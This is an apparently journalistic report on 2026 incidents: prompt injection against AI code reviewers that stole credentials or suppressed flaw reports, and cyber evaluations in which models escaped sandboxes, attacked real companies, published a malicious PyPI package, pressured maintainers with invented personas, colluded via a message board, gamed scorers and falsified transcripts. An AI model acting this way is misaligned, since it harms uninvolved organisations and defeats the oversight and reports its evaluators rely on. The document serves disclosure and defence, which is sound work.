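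*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) extended the attack to a dedicated security reviewer, Claude Code Security Review. The reviewer inserted pull request titles into its prompt unfiltered, and its model could run shell commands. Guan wrote a title that made the model collect the Anthropic key and the GitHub token and publish them as a security finding. With two researchers from Johns Hopkins University, Guan then obtained a key from Gemini CLI Action through issue comments, and four credentials from GitHub's Copilot Agent through a hidden comment in an issue. The Copilot attack required a maintainer to assign the issue to the agent first.

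GitHub had added three further defences to Copilot, and Guan got past all of them. A filter removed secrets from the agent's shell, but other programs on the same machine still had them. A scanner checked outgoing code for keys but did not look for encoded ones. A firewall blocked unknown destinations, but it had to let the agent send code to GitHub, where the attacker could collect it.

By default, Claude Code Action refuses to run for anyone who can't write to the repository. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reports in *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026) that this check accepted any automated GitHub account, although anyone can create one and use it to open an issue on a public project. In one of the action's two modes, no other check stopped an attacker, who could then steal credentials that gave write access to the code. Anthropic ran the same kind of workflow on the action's own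 repository, so an attacker could have passed malicious code on to every project that used the action.

Besides these researchers' demonstrations, there have been real attacks. Microsoft began its investigation after seeing injection attempts in public repositories that used several vendors' tools. RyotaK reports that attackers exploited a similar misconfiguration at Cline, which makes a coding agent, on February 17, 2026. Cline's post-mortem describes an unauthorised release of its command-line tool that day.

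### How the vendors responded

| Product and researcher | What the attack reached | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini CLI repository (Daelman) | Test keys | Fixed within four days |
| Claude Code Security Review (Guan) | Anthropic key, GitHub token | Rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity; blocked one command and added the warning; paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action (Guan) | Gemini key | Added protective wording to the agent's instructions; paid $1,337 |
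| Copilot Agent (Guan) | Four credentials | Called it a known architectural limitation; paid $500 |
| Claude Code Action's permission check (RyotaK) | Write access to the repository | Fixed in four days |
| Claude Code Action's file reader (Microsoft) | Anthropic key | Blocked the sensitive system files in six days |

Several of these fixes were quick but narrow. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports Guan's objection that Google had changed the wording but not the agent's tools. Guan also criticised Anthropic for blocking one command when others could read the same data, and recommended giving the reviewer only the tools it needs.

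Microsoft's finding supports that criticism. After earlier reports, Anthropic had made Claude Code Action remove secrets from the environment of its shell commands. That protection did not cover the file-reading tool, which Microsoft used to obtain the key. By June 2026, RyotaK had reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system.

Google later made a deeper change to how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when no human is present. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports attacks, presented in August, on Gemini CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Google gave the flaw in Gemini CLI the maximum severity of 10.

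### Making the reviewer miss a flaw

An attacker doesn't need the reviewer's keys to get bad code merged. Isbarov and colleagues tested this with a pull request that added a security module containing a subtle flaw. Claude, the reviewer, found the flaw when they didn't interfere. They then added a configuration file in which they told the reviewer that a separate team handled that kind of code. Claude followed the instruction and commented only on other matters.

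Coding agents read files named CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md to learn a project's conventions. The runner had fetched the stranger's version of the project, so the agent loaded the stranger's file as if the owner had written it. The attack worked on seven of the nine models tested, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, in all five runs on each. It failed every time on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. A similar request in the pull request's description worked on only three of the nine. Model training has made attacks through the description less effective, but the harness still loads the stranger's file as a more trusted source.

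A model that resisted in all five runs could still fail in up to 43 percent of attempts. The Claude and Codex tests also used the ordinary trigger, under which GitHub does not give forks a model key. They show what happens once a review runs, but they do not show that any stranger could start one.

The researchers ran real workflows in temporary repositories because simulations had missed most of the successful attacks. Of the 69 combinations of attack, model and task they compared, 14 succeeded on GitHub. AgentDojo predicted four of those 14, and two other simulators predicted none. Simulated runners lack details of real ones, such as the token that GitHub's standard download step leaves on the disk.

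They also tested defences on nine attacks and five honest tasks:

| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Honest tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't leave the GitHub token on disk | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files, including the configuration files | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All three together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
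| All three, and only trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

Restricting the reviewer's tools did not stop the attacks on its judgment, because the reviewer can be misled into missing a flaw without using any tools. Only the rule about authors stopped every attack, and it did so by blocking all reviews of strangers' code. Removing the reviewer's power to merge changes prevented an automatic merge, but a maintainer would still have read a misleading review.

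Microsoft recommends that no workflow combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An automatic reviewer of public contributions normally has all three, so following the rule means redesigning the reviewer, for example by keeping secrets away from the part that reads the code.

### Assumed, default and user-made exposure

Anthropic wrote the documentation for the security reviewer on the assumption that strangers can't reach it. That is nearly true on a public project that uses the sample workflow unchanged, because GitHub withholds the key from forks. But that protection comes from GitHub, and Wiz lists the reviewer, along with Gemini CLI Action, among the tools that don't check who triggered them. Jobs started by new issues and comments get full access to secrets, no matter who wrote the issue or comment, so a tool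 without its own check is exposed as soon as a project uses it on those events.

Claude Code Action and Codex do check, which makes their defaults safer but doesn't remove the risk. Besides the flaw that RyotaK found, CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes how a collaborator without write access could insert text into a run that a maintainer had already authorised. Anthropic rated the severity of this second flaw 7.5 out of 10.

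Users add further risk when they switch triggers or turn off the checks. Claude Code Action has a setting that allows all users, and Daelman found that an attacker who could trigger a workflow with this setting could almost always steal a privileged token. Codex is vulnerable only if two unsafe settings are chosen. Wiz found misconfigured workflows in projects that together have more than 200,000 GitHub stars.

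Some of those users were following Anthropic's example. The company's security documentation described the setting that admits everyone as a significant risk, but its official workflow for sorting issues included that setting, with a note that it was required for outsiders to file issues. According to RyotaK, many repositories inherited the problem from that workflow file.

### Who is responsible

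Anthropic can reasonably say that it sold a tool for finding mistakes. Most of the flaws listed in the README are mistakes that honest programmers make, and both examples in the launch announcement came from Anthropic's own engineers. A reviewer can help find such mistakes even if it cannot withstand an attacker. No vendor can yet promise that a model will resist injection, so a plain warning is better than a false assurance. A project that gives secrets to strangers' pull requests has also overridden a protection that GitHub provides by default.

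But Anthropic advertised reviews of every pull request and said the process would ensure that no code reached production without a baseline security check. A buyer could easily conclude that this included code from outsiders, which most needs checking. The warning came only after Guan's report. Anthropic knew how to enforce the limit, because Claude Code Action already refused users without write access. The security reviewer left that check to the customer, but Wiz argues that developers of such tools should build it in.

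The restriction to trusted pull requests can also let hostile text through, because a trusted colleague can submit text that someone else wrote. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a test in which researchers asked Claude Code and Codex to check the security of an altered copy of a public software library. Both agents ran a malicious program that the library's documentation presented as a security checker. The test used the command-line agents, not the review action, but a developer who copies a library into a project also copies its documentation.

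It is fair to hold users responsible for a documented limit if they have to act against it before they are exposed. The security reviewer's sample workflow roughly meets that standard on public projects, thanks to GitHub. Anthropic's issue-sorting example did not, because copying it was enough to expose a project to strangers. Google's case is harder to defend, since Gemini CLI Action had no check of its own and Google's own repository was vulnerable. Vendors are better placed than users to fix such defaults, because one change to an action or its example file can protect thousands of projects whose maintainers never read the security page.

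## Security tests that reached the real internet

AI companies test how well a new model can break into computers before they release it, because the results help them decide which safeguards it needs. During several of these tests in 2026, models that had permission to attack a practice system also attacked organisations that had never agreed to take part. The tests put outsiders at risk, unlike code reviewers in build pipelines, which are themselves at risk because strangers can send them text.

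### What keeps a test inside its limits

Most of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional story and has to find hidden text (the flag) on a practice network. The developer switches off the filters that normally stop customers from using the model for attacks, because otherwise the test would partly measure the filters. The model works alone, often for many hours.

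Evaluators can keep the attack inside the practice network by blocking other addresses, stating the scope of the test in the prompt, and monitoring the run so that they can stop it. The 2026 incidents all began with models having access to the internet. In tests that Anthropic ran with an outside partner, the connection was open by mistake. OpenAI had closed the connection, but its models broke through. The UK's AI Security Institute had opened it on purpose. Neither the prompt nor the monitoring contained the attack in time in any of these cases.

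### A connection left open by mistake

OpenAI disclosed its incident on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar, and it published the results on July 30. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems in six of 141,006 test runs. The six runs hit three organisations, and the earliest attacks dated from April. By publication, Anthropic had reached two of the three, and neither had detected the activity.

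All six runs used test environments from Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers. The prompt described the environment to the model as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag, so containment depended entirely on the network being isolated, which neither company had properly checked.

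One of the tests imitated a malicious employee trying to access a company's production database. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that Irregular normally checks such names against real businesses and websites, but this time missed a little-known domain. The prompt gave the model the name and the practice target's internal addresses. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching that target, found the real company's website instead, and attacked it. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic's later analysis adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

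A more careful check of the domain name would have helped only for a while, because someone could register an unclaimed name after the engineers wrote the test and before a model ran it. Irregular now recommends repeating the check before each run.

In another test, an internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target and looked for alternatives online. It scanned about 9,000 real targets and broke into one company's application with basic, well-known techniques. The model stopped after it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic counts this as one incident because one company lost control of a system, but the scan had already gone far outside any practice network.

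Anthropic's first count was also too low. Its July search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which staff found in August while collecting material for an outside review. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task. Anthropic (2026) then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or greater severity.

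Such events are easy to miss because few runs produce them. Irregular says they occur in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. But evaluators run so many tests that a large programme is still likely to produce one.

### A malware scanner with the wrong threat model

The remaining incident of the three Anthropic reported in July harmed a company that the model had never looked for. Inside the practice network, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions for a fictional company's developers, which included installing a Python package that didn't exist. Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package under that name so that the fictional company's machines would install it.

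The model published the package on PyPI, the real public registry for Python software. PyPI required an email address, and the first email providers required a phone number. The model tried and failed to find money to pay for one, but eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

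One of the 15 was a real security company's scanner, which routinely installed Python packages and checked them for malware. When the scanner installed this package, the hidden code ran and sent the company's credentials to a collection point that Mythos 5 had set up. The model then used the credentials to get further into the company's systems, including a database. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install.

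Anthropic's account leaves open whether the scanner used a language model, but this hardly matters for the threat model, because the scanner did the same job as a malware analysis assistant. Anyone can publish on PyPI, including people who write the malware that the scanner was supposed to find. Yet if Anthropic is right, the scanner's designers assumed that a package could do no harm until after the scanner had examined it. The package ran its author's code during installation, before the scanner reached a verdict, so even a correct verdict would have come too late.

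The scanner was meant to receive hostile packages, but its exposure was still unintended because code from a package could reach credentials for other systems and send them out over the internet. A package scanner can follow the example of Microsoft's sandboxed antivirus by installing each package on a disposable machine that holds no credentials and can't connect to arbitrary addresses. The same package would still have run on such a machine, but it could have stolen little.

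Neither Anthropic's mistake nor the scanner's design excuses the other. An ordinary criminal could have uploaded the same package, and PyPI's users have to expect that from criminals, but not from an AI company's safety test.

### The same tester at four companies

Models from other companies also reached the real internet through Irregular's environments. OpenAI (2026) announced on August 4 that one of its models had exploited a real website because the site's domain matched the fictional target's name, and had then operated the site with credentials it found. Meta confirmed a similar breach by its Muse Spark model a day later. Google's case became public only in September. *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026) quotes press reports that Gemini broke into three companies in May and ended each intrusion after determining that the company was real.

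Google had known about the break-ins since July but said it hadn't considered them worth disclosing, because the model did no harm and stopped. That is a weak reason, since the two organisations that Anthropic contacted in July hadn't noticed the intrusions, which suggests that a victim may learn of such an attack only from the company that caused it. Earlier disclosure could also have let other evaluators check their own environments sooner.

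Irregular traces the later disclosures to the one scenario with the shared name. Anthropic's other incidents took place in different scenarios, so the open internet connection must have affected more than the scenario with the badly chosen name. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the Claude incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. One tester's faulty environment affected four developers, which supports this reading, but the reading explains less about what the models did once they were online. Anthropic at first took a similar view, describing the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but revised it in September after studying how the models had reasoned about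 their targets.

### A barrier that OpenAI's models broke

OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, on computers with no direct internet access. The models could reach only an internal package server, which fetched software from the internet for them. In its disclosure of July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had found a previously unknown flaw in the package server's software and used it to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

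The package server was the weak point in the threat model. OpenAI had installed it as a convenience for downloading packages, but it had a route to the internet and received hostile input from agents whose task was to attack software.

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report it published the same day.

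| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 to 26 | Agents in training runs leave notes for one another on the package server and get online through it. An internal team notices some of this. |
| June 27 | A security tool flags suspicious activity. On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and decide that the run doesn't have to stop. |
| July 4 to 5 | The agents' activity takes the server down. Responders find that agents have gained administrator rights on it. |
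| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations with new restrictions. |
| July 8 | Agents find another way online. |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it. |
| July 19 to 21 | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents. It informs Hugging Face and discloses its role. |

In June, monitoring raised an alarm and people correctly identified the cause. This is the main point of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But OpenAI had no rule for stopping an evaluation when its agents started moving through the network. OpenAI says in its technical report that leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen it in May.

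Hugging Face's first statement, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), described an attack that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out from start to finish. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, worked on it with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

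Through the board, each agent could receive instructions from a source that its designers had never listed. Agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent paused because an action on Hugging Face's systems looked unauthorised. Another agent then posted a "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Such a message works much like a prompt injection, though this one came from another copy of the model under test rather than an outside attacker.

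In its first disclosure, OpenAI said that the models were trying to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had already obtained their task's flag by cheating, and believed that the scorer would reject it unless they appeared to have found it the intended way. In its August account, OpenAI largely agreed, but added that the scorer contained no such check, so these models could have submitted their flags days earlier and received the same score.

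Unsolvable tasks were a major trigger of the incident. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident.

### Internet access given on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents open internet access because they needed to download tools and because a real attacker would have it, so its incident did not involve a break-out. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on August 4, covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked two simulated networks between July 25 and 28. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond the test.

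Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, in a single run. Nine in 43 is a far higher rate than six in 141,006, but the tests differed in difficulty, the models used and what the prompt said about the internet. The comparison still suggests that "one in 10,000" applies to a particular set of tests rather than to the models in general.

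In the most serious case, Mythos 5 found a public software project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise and proposed a change containing malicious code. It then invented several people, used them to press the project's maintainers to accept the change, and sent some of the maintainers emails and files. It also hid instructions in a bug report for any coding agent that might process it. Guan and others had demonstrated this attack on build pipelines, but here the attacker was a model in a safety test.

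A human maintainer refused the change. Another member of the public suspected that the code was malicious and ran it in an isolated environment. The agent briefly gained access to that environment but could do little there. This person had assumed the opposite of what the package scanner's designers assumed, and the same kind of attack reached much less. AISI found no real-world harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

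Some agents also left messages for others. One offered on GitHub to cooperate with other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public. AISI had kept its agents away from its own internal systems but hadn't isolated the runs from one another. OpenAI had the same problem. If separate runs can write to the same place, even a public website, an evaluator has to treat it as a possible channel between them.

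According to OpenAI's announcement of August 4, AISI's prompt listed the practice networks as permitted targets and several systems as forbidden. It included no instructions on how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but other agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task.

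AISI's security team noticed the activity on July 28, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. The team stopped the runs within an hour. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI disabled access to the tested models for all users later that day and briefed authorities including the National Cyber Security Centre.

Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given that the models had their filters off and unrestricted network access. AISI said the risk had been acceptable with earlier models and that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. It was already using detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) noted that open internet access was no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

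### Forms on real websites

Agents can cause this kind of trouble without permission to attack. On October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal work. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Willison quotes a *New York Times* report that the agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the State Department's website. The department didn't process them.

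Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, and it was far smaller than in the summer's break-ins. An incomplete visa form is not processed. But such actions show that a scope listing only targets for attack is too limited. Filling in a form is an ordinary action for a web agent, so a monitor that looks for hacking would probably allow it. The harm comes from a real office receiving the form. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

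### Practices for evaluators

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the summer's incidents, and briefly paused its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, sets out the conditions for resuming testing. The conditions apply to every organisation that tests an unreleased Claude model with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic says it follows them too.

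- **Verified isolation.** The test runs in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The only outside connection goes to the model itself, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. The evaluator checks all this before every evaluation. The model under test also tries to escape, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- **Solvable tasks.** The evaluator confirms that the model can, at least in principle, complete the challenge.
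- **Stated scope.** The prompt lists the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. It gives boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims ("You do not have internet access").
- **Live monitoring.** A monitor that knows the scope watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model breaks the scope, the monitor alerts a human and ends the run.

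The table compares these practices with what happened in the three main cases.

| Practice | Anthropic and Irregular | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified isolation | Would probably have prevented the incidents | A check of settings would have passed; an escape test might have found the flaw | Not applicable while access was deliberate |
| Solvable tasks | In two incidents the model couldn't reach its target | Unsolved tasks dominated the agents' discussions | Some prompts were wrong, but this doesn't explain every case |
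| Stated scope | Missing | Agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined anyway | Stated for the practice networks, silent on internet use |
| Live monitoring | Missing | Raised an alarm, but staff let the run continue | General monitoring only, after up to three days |

Isolation is the most effective measure in this list because it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. But an escape test can only find flaws that the model discovers during the test, and the evaluation may later repeat the same conditions thousands of times, so Anthropic advises partners to run the test for a long time.

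Evaluators also disagree about how isolated tests should be. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may underestimate what a model can do. Anthropic allows exceptions to isolation if it and the evaluator conclude that they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. AISI now requires a justification for each grant of access. Evaluators could also limit access to a short list of destinations, but OpenAI's agents got out through the only connection they were permitted.

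It can be hard to tell whether a task is solvable. METR points out that ExploitGym couldn't always determine whether a given flaw was exploitable. Dropping every task that no model has solved would also remove the hardest tasks, which are the most likely to reveal a new ability. An agent that could declare a task impossible without penalty would have less reason to look elsewhere for a solution. The fourth Anthropic incident, in which the model couldn't abort its task, also suggests that such an option would help, though Anthropic's practices don't require one.

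Monitoring an attack test is difficult because most of the monitored activity is an attack. Irregular says that ordinary security tools and most classifiers flag the permitted actions too. If one run in 10,000 leaves its scope and a monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. An evaluator can accept this more easily than most companies can, because ending 100 test runs early does little harm, whereas the same error rate on customers' systems would be intolerable.

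Like the models that checked GPT-Red's submissions, the monitor receives hostile input. Anthropic tested several monitors on its own incidents. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A separate set that reviewed the models' reasoning after the fact would have missed Mythos 5's upload to PyPI, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation persuaded the monitor too. METR found that agents at OpenAI had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. As with penetration-testing agents, network traffic recorded where the model cannot alter it is better evidence than a transcript. The destination of a connection is also easier to check against a scope than its purpose.

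### Questions from reviewers and regulators

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth an estimated $400,000, for its experiments. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. The team had so much data that it had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

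Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that METR's review covered a narrow period, July 7 to 13. METR gives the formal start as June 26, but almost all the transcripts it read were from July 7 or later. The review excluded the earlier events in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's handling of the investigation. METR also didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report, which is the main source for the alert of June 27 and the decision to let the run continue.

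The written terms of Anthropic's agreement with METR are broader. The agreement covers all four incidents in Irregular's environments, gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period, and allows employees to share confidential information. It initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. AISI also said it intended to have METR review its incident.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the European Commission's AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the questions concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The tests failed on similar points, particularly the reliance on an outside evaluator.

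The companies may be able to argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover such tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about this, and that some point to the Act's exemption for research. In OpenAI's case, the model that drove most of the attack was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. If the exemption covers it, the rules would apply to a model that customers use behind several layers of safeguards, but not to a more capable one running without them. But a developer has to run dangerous tests somewhere to find out what a model can do, and a rule that punished every such test could leave regulators knowing less.

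The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations could begin that month, and fines could reach 3 percent of yearly sales.

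## Whether a model can tell a test from the real world

In the 2026 incidents, once the network was open and nobody had stepped in, only the model could still have detected that its target was real. A model that reliably recognizes real targets could keep its attacks within scope even when the other safeguards fail. Anthropic could check how close its models come to this because it had full records of the runs and could restart a model from any point in them. It published the results in September 2026, covering three models in depth: Mythos 5 (the PyPI upload), Opus 4.7 (the company with the matching name) and the internal research model (the one that stopped).

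### Re-running a model from the record

The record of a run contains the model's written reasoning, its commands and the replies to them. To resample, the researchers cut the record just before a decision and change one thing, such as the security certificate in the latest reply. They then have the model continue the edited record many times. If the continuation lasts several turns, a second model simulates the outside systems. A grader model decides whether the harmful action occurred. Everything before the edit stays the same, so if the model acts differently, the edit is probably the cause.

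A model restarted in the middle of an attack may continue the attack partly because it has read a long account of its own earlier actions. The grader can also be badly calibrated. Anthropic therefore trusts differences between conditions more than any single rate.

### Mythos 5 and the signs of reality

Mythos 5 correctly believed that its practice network was simulated, and it seems to have kept believing it was in a simulation after it reached the internet. At one point it remarked that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups seemed like the real internet. In the next step it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real and unacceptable attack, then decided that this internet was probably simulated. According to Anthropic's July report, two of its reasons were that it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates and that the systems' clocks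 showed the year 2026. Both details were real, but a model whose training data ends earlier can mistake such details for signs of a simulation.

The researchers restarted Mythos 5 at two points, one while it was exploring and one just before it committed to the PyPI plan. They edited the replies to include technical details that pointed either to a real system or to a fake one. With the realistic details at the second point, the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. But it still took actions outside its sandbox in about 45 percent of runs, whichever details it saw. In one run it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

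The model changed its behavior only when the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not an emulation. With that line, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

Reminding the model that only the systems named in the task were in scope also worked, but the effect faded quickly. When the reminder was the last thing in the model's input, 90 percent of runs stopped. This fell to 55 percent when the model had taken one turn since the reminder, and to 40 percent after three turns. No run stopped without a reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents.

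### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

When the researchers interrupted the attack to ask whether the target was a real operating business, Opus 4.7 answered yes 89 percent of the time and was otherwise unsure. But it also answered 75 percent of the time that it had permission to access the system. It inferred that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part, because the site was reachable from the practice network and the name matched. When the researchers asked who had granted permission, it always acknowledged that nobody had. Without being asked, it raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5 percent of reruns.

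The reruns tested signs of reality and signs of prohibition separately. The table shows how often the model acted against the company.

| Change to the record | Only read pages or data | Wrote data, scanned or tried to bypass a login |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% |
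| A note from the user forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

More proof that the company was real made almost no difference, since the model already believed it. The notices changed its behaviour because they contradicted its assumption about permission. A component that is licensed to attack may correctly judge whether a system is real and still be unable to tell whether it is allowed to attack it. Professional testers attack real systems with the owners' consent, and a simulated system can be off limits, for example if it belongs to another team's exercise.

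The fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, followed a similar pattern. The model never described its surroundings as simulated, but it treated the outside systems as part of the exercise in 87 percent of its reasoning passages. Anthropic has studied that run less closely.

### The research model's lucky stop

The research model did the most to check whether its environment was real. After its practice target shut down, it ran experiments to test whether the internet it could reach was genuine, and wrote about 50,000 tokens of reasoning on the results. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. When the researchers replayed this part of the run, it reached the same conclusion 75 percent of the time.

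Much later the model came across a company's name, recognised the company as real and stopped. When the researchers restarted it from that point and followed it for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5 percent of the reruns. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping it, the model would probably stop within 130 actions. If its decisions depend heavily on one another, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is true.

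The text the model read just before the decision strongly affected whether it backed off. It never backed off when a fictitious company name replaced the real one, or when the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the internet was simulated. It always backed off when they started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real.

The model would also give up if the rules allowed it. In one set of reruns, the researchers added a command for ending a broken task without penalty. The model used it in every run within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Later, while deliberating about the internet, it used the command within ten turns in 40 percent of runs. This is one of the more practical results in the assessment because the model only has to notice that it can't do the task, not work out what is real.

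### The same evidence, read by fresh copies

Anthropic also checked whether the models could have read the evidence correctly. It gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident without the rest of the record and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79 percent of the outputs as real. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described the evidence as real in three cases, about 1 percent of its actions. It described 72 percent as part of the simulation and did not address the question in the rest.

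The gap was smaller for the research model's period of experiments than for Mythos 5. Fresh copies classified 66 percent of the evidence as real, compared with 31 percent in the original run. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because the research model had spent that period examining whether the evidence was real, while Mythos 5 hardly did so.

Part of the difference is reasonable, because the fresh copies hadn't read a prompt saying that there was no internet. Suppose a model starts out 99 percent sure that its surroundings are simulated, and each sign it sees is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After one sign, it should still be about 97 percent sure, so it is right to keep believing the prompt. After five independent signs, it should be about 71 percent sure that the internet is real. The signs may not be independent, since a perfect replica would explain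 them all, but a tester is unlikely to build a replica of the whole internet.

As evidence mounted that the environment was real, Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it chose the PyPI plan, up to 88 percent of its answers to follow-up questions acknowledged this possibility. The share fell to about 15 percent by its 250th action and was close to zero when it published the package, around action 1,400. The prompt can explain why the model started out sceptical, but not why it grew more certain that the environment wasn't real.

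### Harmful actions in a replicated exercise

Three incidents give little evidence of how often such behaviour occurs, so Anthropic built a simulated version. The model gets a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lies outside the stated scope, and a second model, the auditor, simulates the internet. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something like faking an identity, planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent, Opus 5 in 31 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent.

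The auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. More fundamentally, the exercise can't show what the newer models would do on the real internet if they wrongly decided that it was fake, because in every harmful run the model had correctly said that something about its situation was fake. In 76 percent of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24 percent, it accepted the infrastructure as real but took the people for bots or actors.

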